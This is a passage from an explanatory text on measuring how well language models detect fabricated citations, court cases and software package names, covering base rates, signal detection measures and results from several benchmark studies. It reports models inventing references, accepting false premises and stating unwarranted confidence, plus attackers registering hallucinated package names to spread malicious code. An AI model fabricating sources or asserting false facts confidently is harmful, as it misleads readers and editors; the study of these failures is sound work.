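The precision of flags is the share of flagged references that are in fact fabricated. It falls from 84% to 11% even though the test works equally well in both cases, because there are many more real references to flag by mistake. With a base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *A*, the formula is:

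precision of flags = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*A*)

Agrawal and colleagues use the term "false discovery rate" for the share of kept references that are fabricated. Readers may know it as the share of positive results, such as flags, that are wrong. In the 2023 study, a positive result means that a reference is judged real, so a false discovery is a fabrication that passed the test. The study plotted this rate against the share of all references kept, because a filter that discards nearly everything is of little use to someone who wants a reading list.

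If the assumptions behind d' hold, the tester can work out what other cut-offs would do. A detection rate of 0.90 with a false alarm rate of 0.15 corresponds to a d' of 2.32, and keeping that constant gives these results:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision of flags at 2% | Fabricated share of those kept at 46.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| 98% | 40% | 5% | 3% |

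Someone filtering a model's own list of suggestions usually faces a high base rate. They mainly need to avoid keeping fabrications, and losing some real works matters less because they can ask for more. So they may prefer the cut-off that leaves 3%, even though it discards 40% of the real references. None of these cut-offs makes it safe to cite the remaining works without looking them up. At 9%, a list of ten kept references contains about one fabrication on average.

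The result also depends on the model that wrote the list. In the 2023 study, 76.7% of the titles from the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters were fabricated. With the same detection and false alarm rates, 28% of the references kept from such a list would be fabricated.

An editor who screens submissions faces a much lower base rate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four repositories, estimated the rate of hallucinated citations in August 2025 at 0.21% to 0.39% in arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central, and 1.91% in SSRN. The rate was 2.2% in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. A base rate of 2% is therefore realistic for SSRN and the rejected manuscripts but too high for the other repositories. At a base rate of 0.39%, only about 2% of the flags would be correct.

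For a manuscript with 50 references and a base rate of 2%, the test would flag about eight, of which seven would be real. Even if all 50 were real, the chance of getting no flags would be less than one in 3,000, assuming that the errors are independent. An editor should therefore use flags to decide which references to look up first, and never to reject a paper or accuse an author.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in radiology. Radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because of their response biases. To address this, they examined all the images with a lenient criterion, then re-examined the suspicious ones with a strict one. An editor can use the yes rate as the lenient first step and a catalogue search as the strict second one. The search removes false alarms, but it can't recover the fabricated references that the first step missed. An editor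 who has time to search for all 50 titles doesn't need the first step.

The base rate also varies between manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from papers with a small share of unmatched references, though a few papers had many. Once a search confirms that one reference in a manuscript is fabricated, the others become more suspect, so the editor should look up all of them, whatever their yes rates.

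It is better to leave the base rate out of the question and apply it afterwards than to state it in the prompt and rely on the model to allow for it. Laubrock stated a base rate when asking models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Most models with further training as assistants adjusted their answers by more than the stated rate justified, while those with only the initial training adjusted theirs by less.

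## Early experiments on papers, court cases and software packages

Most of the detection and false alarm rates in the examples so far were hypothetical. The main early measurements for reference titles come from Agrawal and colleagues, who released a study of three OpenAI models in 2023 and published a longer version in March 2024 that added three Llama 2 models. Other researchers soon asked models similar questions about court cases and software packages. Newer models have since replaced those in the studies of titles and court cases, so the percentages from those studies are out of date, but some of the same errors have appeared in later tests.

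### A thousand titles from each model

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from the 543 in the ACM Computing Classification System, a standard subject list for computer science. For each topic, such as "Information retrieval: Retrieval models and ranking", they asked each model for five existing references and told it to output only the titles. This gave 1,000 titles per model. The share of fabricated titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The 2026 biomedical tests by Topaz and colleagues show that fabrication has not disappeared since.

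A title counted as fabricated if a Bing search for its exact wording found nothing. The researchers also tried academic indexes such as Semantic Scholar, but these lacked many real papers. Four experts checked Bing's labels, only for titles from GPT-4, and agreed with 99 or 100 out of 100. Their search links excluded pages dated after September 2021, presumably to match the period covered by GPT-4's training data.

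Agrawal and colleagues also searched by hand for 120 titles from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and printed the closest matches. Most of the labels are right, but a few look doubtful. Bing's match for "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" was a news headline with different wording, and its match for "Network Service Assurance" was a technology company's page about its services. Neither page shows that a publication with that title exists. Bing found nothing for "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy", although the manual search found exactly that title. A model that answered correctly about these titles would have been marked wrong.

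Each model judged only the titles it had generated, so the models are hard to compare. If GPT-4 gets a better result than ChatGPT, GPT-4 may be better at judging titles, or its titles may be easier to judge.

### Asking for the authors instead

The study's rival method, the indirect query, has two steps. The tester first asks the model who wrote the reference, in three separate sessions at temperature 1, using a prompt that requests only the authors' names in a fixed format. The tester then gives the model two of the answers at a time and asks how much the lists overlap, from 0 to 100%, ignoring small differences such as accents and middle initials. The average overlap is the title's score.

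If two of the three lists are identical and the third has no names in common with them, the three comparisons give 100%, 0% and 0%, so the title scores 0.33. If the model replies that it can't find the reference, any comparison involving that reply counts as 0.

Agrawal and colleagues first tried to compare the names with ordinary string matching, which was inaccurate and needed manual tuning. Using a model for the comparison solved this problem but added another step that can go wrong.

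### How well the two methods worked

The table gives the AUC for each method, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. DQ1 is a plain question about whether the reference exists, DQ2 presents the title as an assistant's reply, and DQ3 adds the other titles from the same list. The last column averages the indirect score with the mean of the three direct scores.

| Model | DQ1 | DQ2 | DQ3 | Mean of DQ1–3 | Indirect | Indirect and direct |
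|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.859 | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.927 |
| ChatGPT | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| GPT-3 | 0.555 | 0.588 | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.695 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.504 | 0.631 | 0.572 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.500 | 0.686 | 0.546 | 0.696 | 0.657 | 0.723 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.501 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.575 |

These values come from the paper's charts. Its text gives slightly different ones for GPT-4, 0.887 for DQ1 and 0.878 for the indirect query. Either way, the difference is smaller than each method's margin of error of about 0.02, so the two worked equally well on GPT-4.

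For ChatGPT and GPT-3, asking for the authors was clearly better than any single direct question. Agrawal and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the largest Llama 2 model, but the evidence is weaker. The indirect query scored 0.658 and DQ2 scored 0.631, each with a margin of error of about 0.04. Averaging the three direct questions did as well as the indirect query. For the 13B model, DQ2 had a higher AUC than the indirect query.

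The two smaller Llama 2 models apparently gave the same answer to the plain question, DQ1, for every title, real or invented. The paper reports an AUC of exactly 0.500 for both, with no margin of error, which is what happens when every title gets the same score. The AUC doesn't show whether the answer was "yes" or "no", but in either case no cut-off could have separated the real titles from the invented ones. The 13B model reached 0.686 with DQ2, so it could distinguish some of the titles when the question had a different form.

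Combining the methods gave the highest AUC for every model. The gain was negligible for Llama 2 7B (0.575, compared with 0.574 for DQ2 alone) and larger for GPT-4 (0.927, compared with 0.885 for the best single method). Some of this improvement may come from asking more questions, because the combined score uses 30 direct answers and three author lists. The study didn't test whether 30 answers to DQ1 would have done as well.

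The method reached an AUC of 0.927 with one model, a good result without access to a catalogue, but none of the other five models came close. Later tests also found large differences between models, so a good result with one model is a poor predictor of results with another.

### Which titles caused the errors

Direct queries tended to misclassify plausible-sounding fabrications, such as invented surveys and book chapters, as real. A title of the form "A survey on X" is easy to believe for almost any topic because many real surveys have similar titles. The paper doesn't report how many of the errors were of this kind.

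The indirect query failed when an invented title resembled a real one closely enough to suggest the real work's authors. When asked who wrote an invented operations research book, GPT-4 consistently answered Hillier and Lieberman. For the invented title "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", the model named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of three sessions.

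Two invented titles in the printed samples received a perfect score of 1. ChatGPT produced "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions", which adds a subtitle to a real title. GPT-4 produced "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", and the real title is *Enterprise Modeling with 4EM: Perspectives and Method*. Asking for the authors is therefore weakest against fabrications that are small variations on real works.

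The opposite error was more common in these samples. Agrawal and colleagues print the indirect scores of 30 titles labelled real and 30 labelled fabricated for each of the two models. Flagging every title with a score below 0.5 would have had these results:

| Model | Fabricated titles flagged | Real titles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | 27 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The real titles that scored 0 included *Statistical Inference: An Integrated Approach* and *Handbook of Imaging Materials*. ChatGPT had produced both titles correctly but could not name the same authors twice for either. The samples are small (9 of 30 is compatible with a false alarm rate from 17% to 48%), but they suggest that the indirect query suits someone who can accept losing real references. An editor whose references are mostly real would see far too many of them wrongly flagged.

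The 2026 tests by Topaz and colleagues support the explanation that models often retain a title without its full author list. The models usually got the first author right, so asking only for the first author might cause fewer false alarms. But it would also make consistent answers about invented titles more likely. A tester would have to try it on control titles to see which effect is larger.

### What the experiment cost

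These are the average numbers of tokens that GPT-4 used for each title:

| Method | Tokens in the prompts | Tokens in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| DQ1 | 221 | 67 |
| DQ2 | 300 | 12 |
| DQ3 | 946 | 30 |
| Indirect query | 443 | 140 |

DQ3 used the most tokens because every question repeated the whole list of titles. The indirect query used about twice as many tokens as DQ1. The two performed equally well with GPT-4, so the extra tokens were harder to justify there than with ChatGPT.

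The total cost was $412 at May 2023 prices. GPT-3 accounted for $258 of this, GPT-4 for $74 and ChatGPT for $5. The remaining $75 paid for 3,000 Bing searches. The total leaves out the Llama 2 models, which the researchers ran on their own node with eight graphics processors.

A Bing search, which supplied the correct answers, cost 2.5 cents per title. Generating a title with GPT-4 and testing it with all the methods combined, which gave the best results, cost 7.4 cents. The plain question alone (DQ1) would have cost roughly one cent, judging by its share of the tokens. Agrawal and colleagues describe their methods as "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

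They also acknowledge that all the topics came from computer science, that other wordings might have changed the comparison between direct and indirect queries, and that web search could only approximate the contents of the training data. The later HALLMARK tests, which used four different prompts, confirmed the concern about wording.

Another limit applies mainly to the indirect query. A model may not recognise some names as likely authors, and it may compare author lists less accurately for groups in which many people share the same names. Agrawal and colleagues recommend checking for such biases, and for differences between research fields, before anyone uses the method in practice. Without that check, a publisher could question real references to work by some groups more often than others.

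### Court cases: when "yes" is always the right answer

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested what four models could recall about American case law. In one of their fourteen tasks, they gave the model the name and citation of a case and asked it directly whether the case was real.

They used 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the federal courts, and asked each question once at temperature 0. In one version the prompt contained only the question, and in the other it began with several worked examples. All the cases in the main test were real, so the error rate is the share of real cases that a model rejected. Declining to answer didn't count as an error. The figures in brackets are for the version with examples.

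| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.4% (18.1%) | 23.7% (12.9%) | 17.4% (4.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% (2.9%) | 0.3% (1.8%) | 0.1% (0.4%) |
| PaLM 2 | 5.4% (2.9%) | 2.5% (0.5%) | 1.6% (0.6%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.3% (100%) | 15.7% (100%) | 24.0% (100%) |

A model that answered "yes" to every question would have an error rate of zero on this test. GPT-3.5 scores almost perfectly and GPT-4 much worse. Dahl and colleagues attribute the good results partly to a tendency to answer "yes", which they demonstrate in a separate test with fake cases.

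The other tasks also show that a "yes" from GPT-3.5 meant little. Without examples in the prompt, it accepted 99.7% of the cases from the courts of appeals, but named the wrong court for 64.5% of them and the wrong author of the opinion for 96.5%. A model can recognise a case without being able to name the judge, so these errors alone don't prove that it was guessing. Together with the test on fake cases, though, they make recognition an unlikely explanation for most of the "yes" answers.

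Across all the tasks with known answers, the four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases, as one would expect if they had learned more about famous cases. But when asked whether a case existed, GPT-4 rejected fewer real cases from the district courts than from the Supreme Court. Its answers must have depended partly on something other than how much it had learned about a case. This might have been the format of the citation, because each level of court has its own series of published reports, but the study didn't test this.

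Llama 2's answers depended strongly on the prompt. It accepted most of the cases when the prompt contained only the question, but rejected all 15,000 when the prompt began with worked examples. The study used the same 13B chat model that had apparently given a constant answer to DQ1 in the 2023 experiment.

#### Ten answers to the same question

To measure calibration, Dahl and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the share that agreed with the original answer as the model's confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between this confidence and the share of correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

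With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 had an error of 0.998 on the existence of Supreme Court cases, nearly the maximum. It answered "no" almost every time and was wrong every time. This result is an example of the problem described earlier, in which repetition makes a biased answer look certain.

GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of only 0.008 without examples, but this figure has the same weakness as its error rate. If every case in the test is real, a model that always says "yes" is always right and always consistent, so it appears perfectly calibrated. A test of calibration for titles therefore needs fabricated titles as much as a test of accuracy does.

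#### Consistent answers and false premises

Mirac Suzgun co-wrote both this study and the 2023 study on references. Dahl and colleagues also compared repeated answers for harder questions with no database to check against, but they interpreted them more cautiously. If two answers contradicted each other, at least one had to be wrong, but answers that agreed could still be right or wrong, so the method gives a minimum error rate.

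In the study, GPT-4 contradicted itself in only 8% of cases when asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision. It tended to say that the litigation ended there, although many cases return to a lower court. Like the repeated answer about Hillier and Lieberman, this was a plausible default that the model could give consistently without having learned the facts. Matching author lists are likewise weaker evidence that a reference is real than contradictory lists are that it is fabricated.

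The study also tested questions with a false premise by asking about the dissenting opinion of a judge who had not dissented in the case. For Supreme Court cases, PaLM 2 accepted the premise 99.0% of the time, GPT-4 69.1% and GPT-3.5 33.8%. An indirect query about an invented title also has a false premise, so getting a list of authors is not evidence that the work exists.

Llama 2 almost never accepted the false premise, but it often replied, wrongly, that the case or the judge did not exist. If the researchers had asked only trick questions, they could have mistaken this bias towards "no" for an ability to detect false premises.

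The more recent HALLMARK results show the same two biases, with DeepSeek-V3.2 tending to reject references and Gemini 2.5 Flash tending to accept them. The exact rates for court cases don't apply to papers, because a case name is mostly the parties' names, while a paper's title describes a subject, which gives a model more information for judging whether the title is plausible.

### Names of software packages

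Programmers often install ready-made code, called packages, from public registries. When a language model writes code, it sometimes refers to a package that doesn't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can collect the names that models tend to invent and publish malicious packages under them. Anyone who then runs the generated code may install the attacker's package.

According to a summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on around 40,000 programming questions for *We Have a Package for You!* and obtained over a million package recommendations. Of these, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist, under 205,474 different names.

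Spracklen and colleagues also studied self-detection, or whether a model can recognise the packages it has invented. As in the 2023 experiment on titles, the model judges names it produced itself. But package names are usually a word or two long, and a registry lists every package available from it, whereas no single catalogue lists every publication. Researchers would therefore need to measure accuracy on titles separately.

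Later work on packages had mixed results. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes ten requests for a coding model to use invented packages by name. The model avoided the exact name in nine cases. In six of those, it used real packages instead, such as "torchvision" for the invented "torchvisionx". In the other three, it used a similar name that the researchers still counted as invented or suspicious, such as "fastyaml" for "fastyamlparser".

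This is encouraging compared with the models that accepted any court case in 2024, but with only ten prompts and nine successes, the true rate could be from about 60% to 98%. All ten packages were invented, so the test can't show whether the model would have avoided an obscure real package just as often. The main court case test had the opposite gap, since it contained only real items.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares ways of reducing package hallucination across eight models. For Python, ordinary sampling produced 24.7% invented packages. A strategy labelled "S-Ref" reduced this to 19.0%, and always choosing the most likely token reduced it to 19.3%. "S-Ref" presumably stands for self-refinement, in which a model revises its own output. If so, having the models review their own work added little beyond what a lower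 temperature could do.

In the same comparison, the measured rate depended on how the researchers labelled Python's standard library modules, which come with the language and weren't listed in the registry. Counting these modules as invented raised the rate under ordinary sampling from 24.7% to 32.3%. A tester who checks references against a single database can likewise count real books, reports and theses as invented because the database doesn't cover them.

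Attackers create a further difficulty because they can quickly make an invented package name real by registering it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) proposes comparing each name with a list of the packages that existed before the model's training cutoff. This check flags any package published later, even if the registry now lists it, because the model can't have learned of it in training.

The same check could help with model-generated titles, since some fabricated ones now turn up in searches. It doesn't suit human-written manuscripts, which may cite genuine works published after the training cutoff.

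## How models tested in 2026 perform, alone and with database lookups

The test of four wordings described earlier comes from the HALLMARK benchmark, which also has results for twelve language models working without tools. Kim and colleagues ran the models on 1,119 of its 2,526 entries, 606 faulty and 513 correct. The correct entries are mostly papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty ones by altering real entries, for instance by swapping the author lists of two papers. They also had language models write fictional references, built some entries by hand to evade detection, and collected 108 real fabrications that earlier audits had found.

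### How the task differs from a repeated existence query

Each model gave one verdict per entry ("valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain") at temperature 0, not the repeated answers needed for a yes rate. The verdict covered the full citation, so "hallucinated" was also correct for a real work cited with wrong details.

A model can therefore recognise a title correctly and still fail on that entry. It can also be marked correct for flagging a real paper, even though the right answer to a plain question about whether the paper exists would be "yes". The overall rates measure how well a model checks whole citations, and only some of the 14 error types test whether it can tell real works from invented ones.

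### Twelve models without tools

The models came from seven developers. The rates leave out the few "uncertain" verdicts. The last column is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.297 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 0.265 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 14.6% | 0.176 |
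| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 0.202 |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% | 0.229 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 53.3% | 0.279 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.0% | 55.1% | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 62.3% | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.316 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both caught 91% of the faulty entries, but DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged more than four times as many correct ones. Much of the variation between models comes from bias toward accepting or flagging entries, which signal detection theory measures as the criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly tends to accept entries (−0.85), and DeepSeek-V3.2 tends about as strongly to flag them (0.94). The models also differ in how well they distinguish faulty entries from correct ones, with a d' of 2.3 for Opus 4.7,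 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The F1 score, which combines detection with the precision of flags, can hide how useful a model is. Flagging all 1,119 entries without reading them would score 0.70, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which an editor would find far more useful, scores 0.63. If 2% of references were fabricated, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with 11% for Opus 4.7 and under 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

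The two Claude models had the best calibration, but this result depends on the share of faulty entries in the test set, which was 54%. About 87% of Sonnet 4.6's flags were correct on that set. If only 2% of entries were faulty, 10% of its flags would be correct, and the same stated confidence would be far too high.

Stated confidence can still help rank entries. Sonnet 4.6's confidence levels gave an AUC of 0.93, similar to GPT-4's best result in 2023, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. When Kim and colleagues set aside the 10% of entries on which Opus 4.7 was least confident, its false alarm rate fell from 15.4% to 9.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate hardly changed, because the model's median confidence was 0.95 whether it was right or wrong.

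Asking a second model helps less than it would if the models' errors were unrelated. Qwen3-235B missed 14% of the faulty entries and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 9%. If their errors were unrelated, both models would have missed about eight of the same entries, but they both missed 30.

### Invented works and altered titles

An existence query should catch two of HALLMARK's error types in particular. A "plausible fabrication" is a wholly invented work with realistic details, and a "near-miss title" differs from a real title by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of *Attention Is All You Need*.

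Near-miss titles were the second-hardest type of entry, after real titles paired with another paper's authors. The median model flagged about two-thirds of near-miss titles, and GPT-5.1 flagged 58%. For every other type, including wholly invented works, the median model flagged at least 81%.

Some of the near-miss titles are hardly errors, though. The program that made them sometimes removed an article, changed a British spelling to an American one, or turned "self-supervised" into "self supervised". A model that accepts such a title is right by the standard used to label titles by hand in 2023, so the near-miss results understate how well models judge whether a reference exists.

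A separate set of 341 journal citations that ChatGPT produced gives a cleaner measurement. William Walters and Esther Wilder had checked them by hand for a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote short literature reviews on 42 topics. Kim and colleagues sorted the citations into 172 correct ones, 139 to invented articles and 30 to real articles with a wrong title, author list or journal. All the real articles predate the training cutoffs of the four models tested.

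| Model | Invented articles flagged | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 86.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 distinguished invented articles from real ones very well, although its rates exclude the 15 citations on which it abstained. This is the most encouraging 2026 result for a model working from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked the same question, accepted about two-thirds of the invented articles as real.

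Fabricated references from newer models may be harder to catch. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 94% of the faulty citations from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, partly because more of GPT-4's errors were wrong details in citations to real works. In the main HALLMARK test, references written by language models were also harder to catch than mechanically altered ones. GPT-5.1, which had written most of the fictional references, caught 66% of the model-written references and 85% of the altered ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 72% of the model-written references and 94% of the altered ones.

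When Kim and colleagues rechecked their labels, they found that 23 of the benchmark's 113 fictional references, which language models had supposedly invented, were real papers. Four altered entries also proved correct, bringing the number of wrong labels to 27. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27 as hallucinated, and Opus 4.7 had flagged eight. Control titles invented by a model can also turn out to be real.

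### Small models that flag almost everything

A small model on the reviewer's own computer would keep a confidential manuscript private, so it matters whether one can do this job. Kim and colleagues tried four models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 1,119 entries:

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 94.9% |
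| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% | 94.7% |

All four models flagged more than 95% of the entries, with a median confidence of 0.95. As with the Gemma models in the *HalluLens* tests, the high detection rate therefore doesn't show that they can tell fabricated references from real ones. The largest model did no better than the smallest.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper hosted model, detected 86.6% of the faulty entries with 44.4% false alarms. It did better than the small Qwen models but much worse than Sonnet and Opus.

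These results come from one prompt that lists 14 kinds of faulty entry. Removing the list reduced false alarms in the larger models tested without it. A small model might do better with a plain question about one title. A tester could check this with control titles.

### Papers newer than the training cutoff

To test models on recent papers, Kim and colleagues collected 300 correct entries for conference papers from 2024 and 2025 and added 148 faulty ones. Most models flagged these correct entries much more often than correct entries for papers from 2021 to 2023. Some of the cutoff dates below are estimates.

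| Model | Training cutoff | False alarms, 2021–2023 | False alarms, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | by August 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by August 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
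| Claude Opus 4.7 | by October 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1 also caught more of the faulty entries in this set, 96% instead of 84%, but only because it flagged nearly every entry. The main change was a stronger bias towards answering "hallucinated", with its criterion moving from 0.38 to 1.22, while its sensitivity (d') fell slightly, from 1.21 to 1.03.

False alarms are more common for papers published later relative to a model's training cutoff. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 56% of the papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data end about eleven months later, wrongly flagged 28% and 57%. The 2024 papers were all published before GPT-5.4's cutoff, so a model can answer "no" even when a paper is old enough to appear in its training data.

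A late training cutoff isn't enough to keep a model from wrongly flagging recent papers. Qwen3-235B has a later cutoff than either Gemini model but raised many more false alarms. The two Gemini models have the same cutoff, yet Flash wrongly flagged more than twice as many recent papers as Pro. Differences in later training may explain this, but the experiment can't separate them from differences in what each model retained.

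Kim and colleagues tested whether the Claude models accepted recent papers because they could recall them. They gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if the model's author list overlapped the real one by at least half.

| Model | Papers recalled | Accepted, if recalled | Accepted, if not recalled |
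|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 91% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | – | 8% |

Opus 4.7 accepted most of the papers whose authors it couldn't name. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration rather than memory. It could also mean that the model recognised the titles without retaining the authors, or that it accepts any plausible recent paper. All 150 papers were real, so the probe can't rule out the last possibility.

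On the indirect query, Opus 4.7 failed to name enough authors for 71% of these real papers, and the other two models did worse. A tester who treated that failure as evidence of fabrication would reject most genuine recent papers.

The effect of reminding a model of its cutoff varies widely between models. Kim and colleagues added a reminder that told models to answer "uncertain" if the citation might be too recent or if they couldn't recall the paper with confidence. GPT-5.1 then abstained on 94% of the recent entries, but also on 53% of the older ones. Qwen3-235B abstained on at least 95% of both. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little. Only Sonnet 4.6 was selective, abstaining on 49% of recent entries and 9% of older ones. Its false alarm rate on the recent papers it still judged fell from 18.6% to 9.7%.

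Databases can also miss recent papers. Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex can take weeks or months to add a new arXiv preprint. arXiv's own search finds the preprint immediately but doesn't cover the published conference version. A missing database record is therefore weak evidence that a very recent reference is fabricated.

### The same models in May and September

Kim and colleagues ran the two Claude models on 5 May and again on 2 September 2026, using the same model names, prompt, entries, temperature and random seed both times.

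| Model | Detection, May | Detection, September | False alarms, May | False alarms, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 91.6% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.2% | 90.6% | 7.2% | 15.4% |

They attribute the difference to a change in the hosted service behind each model name. They reached both models through OpenRouter, an intermediary, so the models themselves may not have changed.

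Opus 4.7 changed mainly in bias. Its d' rose only from 2.14 to 2.34, while its criterion moved from −0.39, leaning towards "valid", to 0.15, leaning slightly towards "hallucinated". The false alarm rate doubled even though the tester had changed nothing, so a tester needs to run the control titles at the same time as the references.

### Newer models and a second benchmark

Kim and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 70 faulty and 30 correct entries. All three reason before they answer, so the researchers varied the number of tokens allowed for each reply.

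With a limit of 256 tokens, 66% of GPT-5.5's replies were missing or unreadable because the reasoning had used up the allowance. The scoring counted these replies as "valid", which gave a detection rate of 10%. With 4,096 tokens, only 1% of the replies failed and the detection rate rose to 64%. The 2023 rule counts an empty reply to an existence question as "no", so under that rule the same fault would have produced many false alarms.

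With enough tokens, the three models detected between 63% and 70% of the faulty entries, and none wrongly flagged more than one of the 30 correct ones. They were cautious about flagging entries, more like Gemini 2.5 Pro than GPT-5.1, although a model with no false alarms in 30 entries could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 11%. The sample contained only five wholly invented works, too few to show whether newer models have become worse at detecting them. At the largest token allowance, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught two of the five and the other two models caught one each.

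Results for two of these models look different in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, May 2026). The researchers asked chatbots to sort 2,450 citations into "real", "hallucinated" and "potential" (for cases that available records can't settle). They made the citations by altering one part of a real reference at a time. The last column gives the share of 200 altered or invented titles that the chatbot identified as the error.

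| Model | Real citations labelled hallucinated | Faulty citations labelled hallucinated | Wrong titles identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.3% | 86.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 46.3% | 19.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed almost identically on the HALLMARK sample, but in this test GPT-5.5 caught twice as many faulty citations as Gemini. Li and colleagues don't say whether the chatbots could search the web, so we can't tell from their figures how well a model does from memory. A difference in web access would explain the gap, but so might the prompt or the kinds of error.

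The table leaves out a bias that appears in the "potential" cases. These 271 citations describe real works but use a nickname for an author or include a detail, such as a volume number, that no database records. GPT-5.5 called 174 of them hallucinated, and all 174 would be false alarms for someone who only wanted to know whether the works existed.

The chatbots also identified fewer of the wrong titles when they had to read the references from a PDF instead of a clean bibliography file. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 90.5% to 72.2%, and Opus 4.7's fell from 75.0% to 53.0%. Poorly copied text can therefore hide an error in the title.

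*CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark, compares language models and commercial checkers on citations with human-checked labels. According to Li and colleagues, it allows only two verdicts, real or fake, so it has no category for such unresolved cases.

None of these tests repeats the 2023 experiment. They show how reliable a single verdict from a newer model is, but not how much reliability would improve with ten answers to a direct yes/no question.

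### Why adding databases can make a model worse

Giving a model access to several databases can raise its false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per entry in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, and its false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Sonnet 4.6 with a lookup program detected 99.0% of the faulty entries but wrongly flagged 43.1% of the correct ones, more than three times the share it flagged alone in the run from the same period.

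The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing, so the more databases they search, the more often they will wrongly flag real papers. If three databases each lack a random 20% of real papers, at least one will lack a given paper 49% of the time, but all three will lack it less than 1% of the time. Real gaps overlap more than this, because an obscure paper may be missing from every database.

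To test the rule without a language model, Kim and colleagues searched the three databases for the title of every entry and applied different rules to the same results:

| Flag the entry if | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| most of them lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

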